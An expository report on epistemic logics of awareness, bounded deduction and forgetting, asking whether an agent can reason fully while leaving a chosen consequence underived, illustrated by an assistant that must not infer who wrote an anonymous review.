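# Epistemic logics of awareness and bounded deduction, and whether they can model an agent that leaves chosen consequences underived

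## Deductive closure and logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. Logicians use it to state exactly what an agent (a person, a computer program, a player in a game) knows and which principles that knowledge obeys. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), modern epistemic logic began with G. H. von Wright's work in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation the field has used since.

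In Hintikka's system, and in most of its descendants, an agent believes everything that follows logically from what it believes. No person or machine does this, so logicians have built several families of weaker logics for reasoners who miss consequences because their time, memory or attention is limited. A further question is whether these logics can describe an agent that reasons fully in one region of its knowledge while certain chosen consequences stay underived.

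The *deductive closure* of a set of sentences is the set of all sentences that follow from it. A set is closed if it contains every sentence that follows from it. An agent is *logically omniscient* if it believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be. For logical purposes, it amounts to a list that marks every basic sentence true or false. The usual rules then determine whether compound sentences are true. For example, "φ and ψ" is true at a world exactly when φ and ψ are both true there.

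The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Zoe, who is listening to a yard she cannot see. The yard may or may not have a hen in it, and may or may not have a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the other two apart. She therefore knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

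Under Hintikka's more general definition, an agent believes a sentence when it is true in every world the agent considers possible. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella (2007) write W for the set of all worlds in a model and W′ for the subset the agent considers possible. The formula Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is then true if and only if φ is true at every world in W′. Learning something shrinks W′, so more sentences hold throughout it.

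Strictly, K stands for knowledge and B for belief, and knowledge obeys the extra principle Kφ → φ, which means that what an agent knows is true. Closure does not depend on that principle, so K can stand for both notions here. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) also uses a single operator for both.

### Why belief comes out closed

Suppose an agent believes φ and also believes φ→ψ ("if φ then ψ"). Take any world in W′. Both sentences are true there, and a world obeys the truth rule for "if", so ψ is true there as well. This holds for every world in W′, so the agent believes ψ. That is the closure axiom:

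(Kφ ∧ K(φ→ψ)) → Kψ

Under this axiom, an agent who knows φ and knows that if φ then ψ also knows ψ. The inference from φ and φ→ψ to ψ is called *modus ponens*, and the axiom assumes that the agent makes every such inference from what it knows without any effort.

A rule accompanies the axiom: if φ is a logical truth, infer Kφ. In words, the agent knows every logical truth. The reason is that a logical truth holds at all worlds whatever, and so at all those the agent considers possible. (The rule does not make the agent know every truth. Zoe still has no idea about the dog.)

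Together, the axiom and the rule give full closure. Suppose the agent knows φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which jointly imply ψ. Then φ₁→(φ₂→(φ₃→ψ)) is a logical truth, so the agent knows it by the rule. Applying the axiom three times, once for each premise, gives Kψ. The same argument works for any finite number of premises, however long the proof from them to the conclusion.

The problem is worse for an agent with contradictory beliefs, who ends up believing every sentence. No world makes both φ and ¬φ true, so if an agent believes both, the set W′ of worlds it considers possible is empty, and every sentence is trivially true throughout W′. Many systems avoid this by requiring W′ to contain at least one world, but then no agent can hold contradictory beliefs.

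### The separate forms of omniscience

Logical omniscience is really a bundle of conditions, and a logic can drop some of them and keep others. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, and Artemov and Kuznets list six that largely overlap with them. The main ones are these:

| Form | Condition |
|---|---|
| Logical truths | If φ is a logical truth, the agent knows φ. |
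| Logical implication | If φ implies ψ, an agent who knows φ knows ψ. |
| Logical equivalence | If φ and ψ imply each other, an agent who knows one knows the other. |
| Known implication | An agent who knows φ and φ→ψ knows ψ. |
| Joining a conjunction | An agent who knows φ and knows ψ knows "φ and ψ". |
| Splitting a conjunction | An agent who knows "φ and ψ" knows φ and knows ψ. |
| Weakening to a disjunction | An agent who knows φ knows "φ or ψ", for any ψ. |

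Jago uses "closure under conjunction" to mean splitting a believed conjunction into its parts, while Artemov and Kuznets use it to mean joining separate beliefs into a conjunction. Joining is a much stronger condition, because it gives an agent the consequences of all its beliefs taken together.

Jago states that the conditions on logical truths and on valid implications jointly entail closure under known implication. This holds only if the agent can combine its beliefs. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes an established kind of model in which an agent's information comes in separate pieces. The agent believes whatever follows from any single piece, including all logical truths. But if p is one piece and p→q is another, the agent does not believe q.

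Artemov and Kuznets instead distinguish these forms of omniscience by how much reasoning they take. Knowing every logical truth, or everything a sentence implies, may take a very long proof. Applying a known implication or joining two known sentences into a conjunction takes one *derivation step*, which is one application of an inference rule such as modus ponens. It seems hard to call an agent rational if it cannot manage a single step. But every proof consists of single steps, so an agent whose beliefs are closed under each of them believes the conclusion of any proof whose premises it believes. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that it seems impossible to model an agent that is both rational and free of all these forms of omniscience. Most of the difficulty in the later logics comes from this conflict.

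### Knowing the rules of chess

Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two computer agents about to play chess. One asks the other whether it knows the rules, and it does. Chess is finite, so the rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. The first agent therefore infers that the second knows whether White can. The second agent reflects and agrees, and they see no reason to play.

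Neither of them knows this, because the tree of possible games is far too large for them to search. Their mistake is to assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Chess remains unsolved. In September 2026, Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reported Musk's prediction that it would be entirely solved.

The size of the search space explains only part of the problem. Tic-tac-toe is the same sort of game as chess with a tiny search space, and Artemov and Kuznets point out that adults sometimes lose at it, which an agent in Hintikka's framework who knew the rules could never do. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz considers a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain afterwards how a bishop move leaves two replies that both lose, but this would tell the player nothing new, since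 the player already knew how the pieces move. Schwarz calls this a failure of access rather than ignorance, because the player had all the required information but had not put it together.

### Implicit and explicit belief

The usual way to describe such cases is to distinguish implicit from explicit belief. *Implicit belief* is what follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. *Explicit belief* is what the agent holds and can use. Konolige's players explicitly believe the rules of chess, but only implicitly believe the answer to whether White has a forced win. Similarly, Artemov and Kuznets remark that a large integer contains all the information needed to factor it, but that this does not make factoring it feasible.

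According to Klassen and colleagues, Hintikka mentioned in 1962 that K could be read as what follows from an agent's knowledge, though he did not favour this reading. Levesque took it up in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). On his account, logical omniscience correctly describes implicit belief, but explicit belief needs a different logic.

A model of an agent that leaves a chosen consequence underived needs the distinction between implicit and explicit belief. With K alone, the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot lack a consequence ψ. A second operator allows ψ to be an implicit belief but not an explicit one. The distinction does not explain why the agent lacks the explicit belief, or show whether it would have it after another minute's thought. Klassen and colleagues therefore consider a single kind of explicit belief too coarse, since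 the effort an agent should spend on a problem depends on the context.

### Is the idealisation harmless?

Hintikka recognised that his rules depart from ordinary speech. He called it "clearly inadmissible" to infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since the person may fail to see the connection. He defended the rules as capturing a different notion, which he called defensibility. Suppose a speaker says "I know that p, but I don't know whether q", and an argument the speaker would accept leads from p to q. A speaker who heard the argument and still made the statement would be irrational. The statement is indefensible in this sense, even though it may be consistent.

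The philosopher Roderick Chisholm replied that such a statement can be plainly true, and that the speaker should instead be criticised for neglecting to draw the consequence. Jago asks what counts as an argument. If the agent would have to accept it, defensibility does not match Hintikka's logic. Almost everyone accepts that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, which is not a truth of logic, and nobody could accept a proof whose sentences are too long to read. If any correct logical proof counts, the two match exactly, but then the defence is only that the agent knows q because q is provable, which is the claim that needed defending. This seems decisive against using defensibility to justify the closure rules for knowledge, but it does not affect the more modest claim that the rules describe implicit belief.

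Possible-worlds models also have a practical defence. Halpern and Pucella observe that they have worked well in distributed computing, security and game theory, where logical omniscience is not always a problem. It does no harm as long as nobody expects the agent to compute its implicit knowledge or answer questions from it. In other cases, it makes the model unsuitable. For example, a security analyst may want to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number, but a logically omniscient adversary would already know the factors.

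Others have defended closure by arguing that deduction teaches nothing new, since the premises already contain the conclusion. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, traces this answer to Plato's *Meno* and finds it unsatisfying, because the closure principle implies that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) knows all its theorems. Jago adds that mathematicians surely learned something when the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared. A subtler version of the defence holds that the apparent ignorance is about words. Someone who has never met the word "dodecahedron" may say they don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces, but they lack only a fact about English. Schwarz grants that this explains some cases, but not the overlooked checkmate, where the player understood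 every word.

For anyone who wants to describe reasoning, the most damaging objection to logical omniscience is the one Robert Stalnaker made in 1991. In a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, he wrote that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Computation gives an agent something it did not yet have, so an agent that already has every consequence has nothing to compute. Stalnaker found it hard to see what use a logic of knowledge could be if it left out such activities as a harmless simplification. His objection applies fully to an agent that is meant to make some inferences and not others, because the logic has to describe which inferences it makes.

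### The families of reply

Recent work tends to treat logical omniscience as a matter of degree. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as finding the right balance between idealisation and the agents' logical abilities.

Syntactic approaches list the sentences an agent knows and place no closure condition on the list. Awareness logics, which go back to Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, count a sentence as an explicit belief only if the agent is able to consider it. Impossible-worlds semantics, which Hintikka adopted in 1975, lets the agent treat some scenarios as possible even though laws of logic fail in them. Logics of local reasoning divide an agent's beliefs into clusters that the agent does not combine. In algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows a sentence exactly when its own procedure returns "Yes" for that sentence. Step-counting logics,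 such as one proposed by Duc, label each item of knowledge with the number of reasoning steps that suffice to reach it.

Artemov and Kuznets are sceptical of most of these. In their view, nearly all the proposals that do not measure effort put a filter between the agent and its implicit knowledge. Without conditions on the filter, the agent may fail at a single modus ponens, but conditions strong enough to restore its rationality usually bring back too much of the omniscience.

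## What it means to leave a chosen consequence underived

Artemov and Kuznets worry about filters that make an agent miss easy conclusions by accident. A designer might also want a filter that deliberately blocks certain conclusions while the rest of the agent's reasoning works normally. Here, *selective non-inference* means that an agent reasons fully inside some region of its knowledge but does not derive chosen consequences of sentences it keeps.

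Privacy is one reason to want an agent to leave a chosen consequence underived. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz 2022) defends the principle that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. It rejects the more common view that an inference can itself violate privacy. On that view, someone who works out a secret may violate privacy even if they never reveal it.

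### An anonymous review

Suppose a company's software assistant handles an anonymous review. It has to answer questions about the review, such as which policy applies to it, but it is not supposed to work out who wrote it. Its *base*, the list of sentences it starts from, has nine members:

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The review came from the Lisbon office's upload page. |
| q | The review cites an unpublished dataset. |
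| p→r | If p, the author works in Lisbon. |
| q→s | If q, the author had access to the data. |
| r→u | If the author works in Lisbon, the author speaks Portuguese. |
| s→t | If the author had access to the data, the author signed the data agreement. |
| r∧s→f | If the author works in Lisbon and had access to the data, the author is Dana. |
| t∧u→f | If the author signed the agreement and speaks Portuguese, the author is Dana. |
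| r∧s→v | If the author works in Lisbon and had access to the data, the internal review policy applies. |

The only forbidden sentence is f, "the author is Dana". It follows from the base in four steps. Modus ponens gives r from p and p→r, and s from q and q→s. Joining these gives r∧s, and modus ponens with r∧s→f then gives f. A second derivation of f, through t and u, takes six steps. The harmless conclusion v also takes four steps, and the first three are the same as for f.

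### Four conditions

Let S be the set of sentences the agent explicitly believes at a given moment, and let G be the region. Selective non-inference then amounts to four conditions:

- **Retention:** S contains every sentence in the base.
- **Region reasoning:** S contains every consequence of S that lies in G.
- **Omission:** S contains no forbidden sentence.
- **Distance:** no forbidden sentence is within n derivation steps of S.

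This definition is not in the literature. This report introduces its four conditions to make the question exact, and someone with a different purpose might reasonably weaken one of them.

Distance requires that no forbidden sentence be a *trivial consequence* of what the agent believes, a term Bjerring and Skipper define in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. A sentence is a trivial consequence of a set if an agent can infer it from that set by applying its inference rules at most n times. Bjerring and Skipper leave n and the rules open, because an inference that is trivial for an experienced logician may not be trivial for a first-year student.

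Omission alone would be too weak. Bjerring and Skipper propose testing an agent's logical competence by asking whether a trivial consequence of its beliefs is true and seeing whether it can immediately answer "yes". An assistant that lacks f but is one step away from it may satisfy omission and still name Dana as soon as somebody asks. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, discusses a similar case, in which a person's mind wanders just before an obvious next line in a proof they are writing out. They have neither written nor considered the line, but they would agree to it if asked, and Jago counts this as believing it.

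### Whether the conditions can hold together

Let G be the set of all sentences that do not contain the letter f. Let S consist of the base and every consequence of the base that is in G. Retention holds by construction. Region reasoning holds because everything that follows from S already follows from the base, so any such sentence in G is already in S. Omission holds because f is neither one of the nine sentences nor in G. The first three conditions are therefore compatible, even when the region is very large.

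Distance fails, however. The sentence r∧s does not contain f, so it is in S, and so is r∧s→f, which belongs to the base. One application of modus ponens now gives the forbidden sentence f, which was four steps away before the region was closed. No other choice of S would help with this region, since retention requires S to contain the conditional and region reasoning requires it to contain r∧s. The same thing happens whenever some derivation of f from the base has all its intermediate lines in G, because S then contains all those lines and only the last step remains.

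*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) states a more general version of this. It measures how deep a sentence lies relative to a set of available premises, which themselves have depth zero, and enlarging that set can never increase the depth. (Depth follows the longest chain leading to the sentence, not the total number of steps. From the base f has depth three, because r and s can both come at the first level. From S it has depth one.)

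A designer could shrink the region instead. Dropping r∧s and t∧u from G puts f two steps away, because the assistant can still join r and s itself. The assistant's beliefs are then strange, since it holds s∧r but not r∧s. To keep f at its original four steps, the designer would have to drop r and s as well, which would remove much of the useful reasoning about the author.

All four conditions can hold if the region is small enough. If G contains only v, then S can be the base plus v, and f stays four steps away. The assistant then believes that the internal review policy applies but holds none of the lines that lead to this conclusion. Either something else worked it out, or the assistant once held those lines and discarded them.

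### Ignorance, inability and other ways to lack a conclusion

An agent may lack an explicit belief in f for several other reasons, and most of them are easier to arrange.

*Ignorance* is a lack of information. If q is missing from the base, f no longer follows, and the assistant can't deduce who wrote the review, however long it reasons. Retention excludes this case because all nine sentences stay in the base, so f remains an implicit belief.

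In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, Rasmussen (2015) says that *inability* can have two sources. An agent may run short of time, memory or computing power, or its reasoning mechanism may be incomplete. Rasmussen's example of the second is an infinitely powerful chess computer that lacks one of the rules of chess, which is slightly awkward because the missing rule could equally count as a missing premise. In the review case, region reasoning excludes both sources as long as v lies in the region and the assistant has to derive v itself. The derivations of v and f use the same rules and the same number of steps, so an assistant without the resources or rules to derive f would also fail to derive v.

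*Forgetting* is harder to exclude, because the four conditions describe S at one moment. An assistant that derived f and then deleted it would satisfy omission afterwards, so the conditions must hold throughout the agent's reasoning. Rasmussen's logic includes a persistence axiom, which says that an agent keeps everything it knows however it goes on to reason. If an agent that obeys this axiom lacks f at the end, it never derived f. The axiom assumes a perfect memory and an unchanging environment, and Rasmussen concedes that both are often implausible.

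*Disbelief* would mean believing ¬f, that the author is not Dana. The assistant should believe neither f nor ¬f. With the large region, S contains r∧s and r∧s→f, so if ¬f were added, one inference step would produce a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, region reasoning would then require the assistant to believe every sentence in G, including both p and ¬p. Jago draws a similar distinction for the scenarios in his models of knowledge. A scenario may leave open an obvious consequence of what it represents, but one that represents the consequence as false is trivially contradictory, and no rational agent could take it seriously.

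*Non-disclosure* concerns what a system reveals, and the system may still hold the confidential information itself. In *controlled query evaluation*, a database answers questions without letting the user deduce anything a policy marks as confidential. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple policy of this kind as one that withholds a conclusion "even if the inference has occurred".

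To hide a conclusion from a reader who can reason, a system must also withhold answers that would let the reader derive it. Cima and colleagues define a *censor* as a set of true answers that, together with general rules the user already knows, reveals nothing confidential. A censor is optimal if adding any other true answer would reveal something confidential. The system gives only the answers that every optimal censor supports. Suppose the reader of the review knows the seven conditionals. Among the single-letter sentences, one optimal censor contains p, r, u and v, and the other contains q, s, t and v. Only v is in both, so the system would confirm v and withhold f and the other six letters.

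Selective non-inference does not provide this protection. An assistant that has never derived f could still pass p and q on to a reader, who would then identify Dana. Conversely, a censored database can derive f internally and still keep it from every reader. A designer who wants both properties has to arrange for each separately.

### The collapse argument

The conflict between region reasoning and distance is an instance of the one Artemov and Kuznets describe, between managing every single step and not believing every consequence. Bjerring and Skipper set it out more exactly, in an argument that rests on four premises:

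1. The agent believes every sentence in some set Γ.
2. There is a derivation of a conclusion from Γ, in which each line comes from Γ and earlier lines by one application of a rule.
3. One application of a rule is always trivial.
4. The agent believes every trivial consequence of what it believes.

By the third and fourth premises, the agent believes the first line of the derivation, then the second, which is one step from what it now believes, and so on to the conclusion. If the agent's rules are complete for classical logic, it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. With weaker rules, it believes everything those rules can prove. The argument says nothing about possible worlds, so changing the formal account of belief does not avoid it. (Bjerring has also proved a related theorem about worlds that settle every sentence.)

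For an agent that satisfies retention and omission, the first two premises are true and the conclusion is false, so one of the other two premises must fail. If every rule application is trivial, the agent has to refuse at least one trivial inference. More specifically, by Rasmussen's version of the argument, every proof of the missing sentence contains a step that the agent has not taken although it believes everything the step needs. The refusal may come early or late. If the assistant refuses to infer r from p and p→r, it blocks both routes to Dana at once, but it also loses u and v. If it closes the whole region, it loses only f, but it has to refuse two inferences, one from r∧s and one from t∧u.

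Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could still count as rational. Jago uses the term *epistemic oversight* for a failure to know a trivial consequence of what one knows. He accepts that every real agent has such oversights, but argues that nobody can point to a particular one without treating the agent as irrational. He compares this with vagueness. A party guest who takes enough sweets from a box is greedy, but nobody can say exactly which sweet made the guest greedy. Similarly, on his view, an agent's knowledge stops at some step in a long proof, but it is always indeterminate which step.

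Selective non-inference, by contrast, requires the designer to decide in advance exactly which conclusion will be missing. Bjerring and Skipper give an example that suggests this is possible. An artificial agent believes only p₁, p₁→p₂, p₂→p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, and it definitely does not believe p₂. The example seems right for explicit belief, where the designer can list what the agent holds. It is less convincing against Jago, whose notion of belief extends to whatever the agent would agree to if asked. In that sense, the agent may already believe p₂, and the assistant may already believe f once f is one step away.

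Bjerring and Skipper resolve the conflict for ordinary reasoners by giving up the fourth premise. On their account, a competent agent need not already believe the trivial consequences of its beliefs, as long as it can infer them when needed, and they develop a dynamic logic to describe this ability. Their solution does not help the assistant, which must lack both the belief in f and the ability to form it on demand.

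### Is every single step trivial?

One could deny the third premise, which Bjerring and Skipper defend only as plausible for standard rules such as modus ponens, joining two sentences into a conjunction, and removing a double negation. In Rasmussen's logic, each rule can take its own amount of time, so a single application could exceed an agent's time budget. But the last steps to f and v both apply modus ponens, so any budget that rules out one also rules out the other.

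Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, doubts that the length of the sentences is a good guide to how hard an application is. A contradiction that repeats "Fx" ten times next to a single "not Fx" is long but easy to spot, while a much shorter formula with nested conditionals can take real work. The sentences in the review example are all short, so length wouldn't explain any difficulty there.

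A model could also stop trivial steps from accumulating. Bjerring describes a "moderately ideal" agent that never misses anything it can infer in one step from what it already knows. If it knows (A∧B)∧C, it also knows C, but it may not know A, which is two steps away. This works only if the agent extends its initial knowledge once. One step also gives A∧B, and if that were added to the initial knowledge, A would be only one step away. An assistant that extended its initial knowledge just once would have r and s but not f. It would also lack v, so it would not be reasoning fully in the region.

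Jago defines trivial consequence so that a chain of trivial inferences can add up to a non-trivial one. An agent can trivially remove one layer at a time from a long nested conjunction, but the innermost sentence is not a trivial consequence of the whole. An agent that comes to believe each intermediate result still reaches the innermost sentence, so the definition alone does not prevent the collapse. Jago therefore also needs his claim that oversights are indeterminate.

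The best case against the third premise is in D'Agostino and Floridi's *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009). They observe that some rules require an agent to suppose something its premises do not contain. In a proof by cases, an agent that knows "P or Q", P→R and Q→R must suppose P and derive R, then suppose Q and derive R again, before it can conclude R. Proof by contradiction also involves a temporary supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions *virtual information* and argue that they largely explain why propositional reasoning is difficult. When reasoning uses no virtual information, a procedure can decide whether a conclusion follows in time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Logicians generally believe that no comparably fast procedure exists for full propositional logic.

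If proofs by cases do not count as trivial, an agent can believe all the trivial consequences of its beliefs without being logically omniscient. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) describes a hierarchy of intermediate logics that limit how many suppositions an agent may nest inside one another. The hierarchy reaches classical logic only when there is no limit.

Barring reasoning by cases could keep some forbidden conclusions underived. If the records showed only that the review came from either Lisbon or Porto, and that Dana was the author in either case, an agent that never reasoned by cases would not reach Dana's name, and it would not have to refuse any inference it normally makes. But it would also miss every harmless conclusion that needs a proof by cases. In the actual example, the agent can derive f by applying modus ponens three times and joining two sentences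 once. None of these steps uses virtual information, so even an agent limited to the weakest logic in the hierarchy would work out that the author is Dana.

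## Awareness: removing a conclusion by removing its vocabulary

A limit on the rules of inference cannot separate f from v. Awareness logics instead start from everything that follows from the agent's information and then specify which sentences the agent can consider.

### The logic of general awareness

Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the full definition of the logic that Fagin and Halpern introduced in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*. For a single agent, an *awareness structure* has four parts:

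- a set of worlds;
- an assignment of true or false to each letter at each world;
- a relation that gives, for each world w, the worlds the agent considers possible there;
- a function 𝒜 that gives, for each world w, the *awareness set* 𝒜(w), which contains the sentences the agent is able to consider at w.

The language has three operators:

- Kφ, for implicit belief, keeps Hintikka's definition, applied to the worlds the agent considers possible at w.
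- Aφ is true at w if φ is in 𝒜(w).
- Xφ, for explicit belief, is true at w if Kφ and Aφ are both true at w.

The whole proposal comes down to one equivalence:

Xφ ↔ (Kφ ∧ Aφ)

Adding this equivalence to the usual axioms for K gives a complete system, in which every valid formula has a proof. No axiom restricts A, so the awareness set can be any set of sentences. Halpern and Rêgo mention that "the agent is aware of φ" might mean that the agent is familiar with every letter in φ, or that it can compute whether φ is true within some time t. Halpern and Pucella explain that, because the awareness set is unrestricted, a suitable awareness structure can represent any finite list of explicit beliefs. For the same reason, the logic guarantees no inferences unless we add conditions on the awareness set.

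### Leaving out one sentence

The review example has eight letters, so there are 256 possible worlds. The base contains p and q, and the other six letters follow from it, so the only world that fits the base is the one where all eight letters are true. The assistant considers only this world possible, so it implicitly believes exactly the sentences that are true there, including f.

Suppose the awareness set contains every sentence except f. The assistant then does not explicitly believe f, but it explicitly believes ¬¬f, because ¬¬f is true at its only world and belongs to the awareness set. It also explicitly believes f∧p and f∨f. A designer could remove these three sentences, but that would leave ¬¬¬¬f, f∧q and infinitely many others that imply f. Removing every sentence that implies f would not be enough. The assistant would still believe p and p→f, neither of which implies f by itself,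 and could derive f from them with one application of modus ponens.

A general rule works better than a list of exceptions. If the awareness set contains the nine sentences of the base and every sentence without the letter f, the explicit beliefs are the base together with all its f-free consequences. This is the set S that met every condition except distance, so awareness logic can describe that state of belief exactly, but f is still only one step away. The state is also strange, because the assistant can consider "if the author works in Lisbon and had access to the data, the author is Dana" but not "the author is Dana".

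### Leaving out a letter

One way to remove the oddity is to require that the awareness set be *closed under subformulas*, so that an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of each of its parts. A program that evaluates a sentence by first evaluating its parts would satisfy this condition. Excluding f then excludes every sentence that contains f, including ¬¬f. But the rules r∧s→f and t∧u→f also contain f, so the assistant loses both, and retention fails for two of the nine sentences in the base.

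The condition also restores modus ponens. If the agent explicitly believes φ and φ→ψ, it implicitly believes both, and so implicitly believes ψ. It is aware of φ→ψ and therefore of its part ψ, so it explicitly believes ψ too. Huang and Kwast obtain the same result in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience* for what they call regular awareness, which requires, among other conditions, that an agent be aware of a conjunction exactly when it is aware of both halves.

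But closure under subformulas does not give full reasoning. The smallest such awareness set that keeps the other seven base sentences has thirteen members: those seven, the letters r, s, t, u and v, and r∧s. The assistant explicitly believes all thirteen, including v. But it doesn't explicitly believe p∧q or t∧u, because neither is part of any of the seven sentences.

A stronger condition removes this gap. Choose a set L of letters and let the awareness set contain every sentence built from them. Halpern and Rêgo describe such awareness as *generated by primitive propositions*, which is their term for letters. Under this condition, explicit belief is closed under every inference within the vocabulary:

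*Suppose an agent explicitly believes φ₁, …, φₙ, these sentences jointly imply ψ, and every letter in ψ belongs to L. Then the agent explicitly believes ψ.*

Explicit belief requires implicit belief, so the agent implicitly believes each of φ₁, …, φₙ. Implicit belief is closed under consequence, so the agent also implicitly believes ψ. It is aware of ψ because all of ψ's letters are in L, and it therefore explicitly believes ψ. The same argument with no premises shows that the agent explicitly believes every logical truth in its vocabulary.

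In the review example, let L contain every letter except f. The assistant then explicitly believes every consequence of the base that does not mention f, so region reasoning holds throughout the large region, and omission holds too. All the explicit beliefs would still be true if f were false and the other seven letters were true, so no correct derivation from them can reach f. Distance therefore holds for any number of steps. Only retention fails, and only for the two rules that mention Dana.

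This is the closest awareness logic comes to selective non-inference, and in this example the drawback seems small. But it assumes a very powerful reasoner. Ågotnes and Alechina (2014) point out in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* that an agent whose awareness depends only on propositional letters is aware of infinitely many sentences of any complexity. They find this counterintuitive for a computer, which has finite working memory.

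### Forgetting a letter

A designer can get the same explicit beliefs by changing the base instead of the awareness set. The operation is known as *forgetting*, and the best-known definition goes back to George Boole in 1854. To forget f in a sentence φ, write φ once with "true" in place of f and once with "false", and join the two with "or":

φ[f/true] ∨ φ[f/false]

Forgetting f in φ produces a formula that is true whenever some truth value for f would make φ true. *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) gives the example of forgetting b in (a→b) ∧ (b→c), which leaves a→c, so the implication from a to c survives the removal of b.

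To apply this to the review, let B be the conjunction of all nine base sentences and C the conjunction of the seven that do not contain f.

1. With f replaced by "true", the rules r∧s→f and t∧u→f hold automatically. What remains is C.
2. With f replaced by "false", the two rules become ¬(r∧s) and ¬(t∧u). What remains is C ∧ ¬(r∧s) ∧ ¬(t∧u), which is contradictory, because C implies r∧s.
3. Joining the two results with "or" gives a sentence equivalent to C.

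Forgetting f therefore deletes the two rules about Dana and keeps everything else.

In 1994, Lin and Reiter extended forgetting to first-order logic, which has relations and quantifiers. They wanted an agent to drop information about earlier states of the world without losing what it knew about the present and the future. They defined how to forget a single fact, such as that Dana wrote the review, and how to forget a whole relation, such as "wrote". First-order logic cannot always express the result of forgetting a whole relation.

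Delgrande's definition covers all these cases. It defines the result of forgetting some symbols as the set of all consequences that can be expressed in the remaining vocabulary. A *uniform interpolant* is a finite way of writing this set down using only the remaining symbols. Boole's formula always gives one in propositional logic. In some other logics there may be none, although the set of consequences still exists.

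Delgrande's definition also shows why forgetting f matches being unaware of it. Both leave the assistant believing exactly the f-free consequences of the original base. But f is still an implicit belief in the awareness structure, whereas the base left after forgetting no longer implies it.

A designer might hope to protect f by forgetting one of the steps that lead to it, but this makes matters worse. Suppose the designer forgets r, "the author works in Lisbon". Replacing r by "false" contradicts p and p→r, so only the version with "true" matters. It contains:

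p, q, u, q→s, s→t, s→f, s→v, t∧u→f

The assistant can now derive s from q and q→s, and then f from s and s→f. The forbidden sentence was four steps from the original base and is now two steps away. Forgetting preserves every consequence that does not mention the forgotten letters, so only forgetting f itself will remove f.

Forgetting f can also preserve information that the assistant could reach only through f. Suppose the base had a tenth sentence, f→m, meaning "if the author is Dana, the author's manager is Rui". Forgetting f would then leave C∧m. The assistant could no longer name Dana, but it would still believe that Rui manages the author.

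### The same content in harmless words

The main limit of both methods is that other words may carry the same content as the word they remove. Suppose the staff list shows that Dana is the only Lisbon employee with access to the data. The company's rules then imply f ↔ (r∧s), meaning the author is Dana exactly when the author works in Lisbon and had access. After the designer forgets f, the assistant still believes r∧s. Anyone who asks who wrote the review can be told "the Lisbon employee with data access".

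The same holds for any definition. If the rules imply f ↔ δ, and δ does not contain f, then a base that includes these rules implies f exactly when it implies δ. Forgetting f preserves δ, because δ is an f-free consequence, so the assistant still has the information that the name f conveyed.

The definition has to come from the general rules, not from the facts of the case. The base implies both f and v, so it also implies f ↔ v, but "the internal review policy applies" does not describe Dana. If no two worlds can obey all the rules and agree on every other letter but differ on f, then the other letters settle f and some definition of it exists. The seven conditionals in the base do not define f, because they allow it to be either true or false when, for example, all the other letters are false. Adding f→r∧s, "if the author is Dana, the author works in Lisbon and had access to the data",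 would complete the definition.

A description that is sufficient to identify Dana can reveal as much as a full definition. By the rules in the base, any one of p, r and u together with any one of q, s and t implies f, which gives nine identifying pairs. To exclude all nine, the designer has to remove one whole group, leaving the vocabulary p, r, u, v or q, s, t, v. These are the same letters as in the two optimal censors for a reader who knows the seven conditionals. The assistant could then reason about where the author works or about the author's access to the data, but not both.

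Some descriptions do not depend on such letters. Huang and Kwast imagine a person who reads in a zoology book that the rabbit is an *Oryctolagus cuniculus*. The reader may not understand the Latin term but believe the sentence anyway because they trust the book. Huang and Kwast call this *indirect awareness*. Similarly, an assistant could believe that the author is the person named in row twelve of the staff list. Removing "Dana" from its vocabulary would not remove that belief. Logics of subject matter are meant to restrict an agent by topic instead of by word.

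### Does awareness describe any reasoning?

*What Awareness Isn't* (Konolige 1986) is an early criticism of Fagin and Halpern's approach. According to Huang and Kwast, Konolige blamed logical omniscience on the use of possible worlds to analyse belief, and suggested rethinking it. They also report two computational procedures that he thought would fit an awareness set. In the first, awareness is a *filter*, and the agent computes every consequence of its beliefs, then discards those outside the set. In the second, which Huang and Kwast call awareness as a *derivator*, the agent has a complete system of deduction but abandons any line of reasoning that requires deriving a sentence outside the set.

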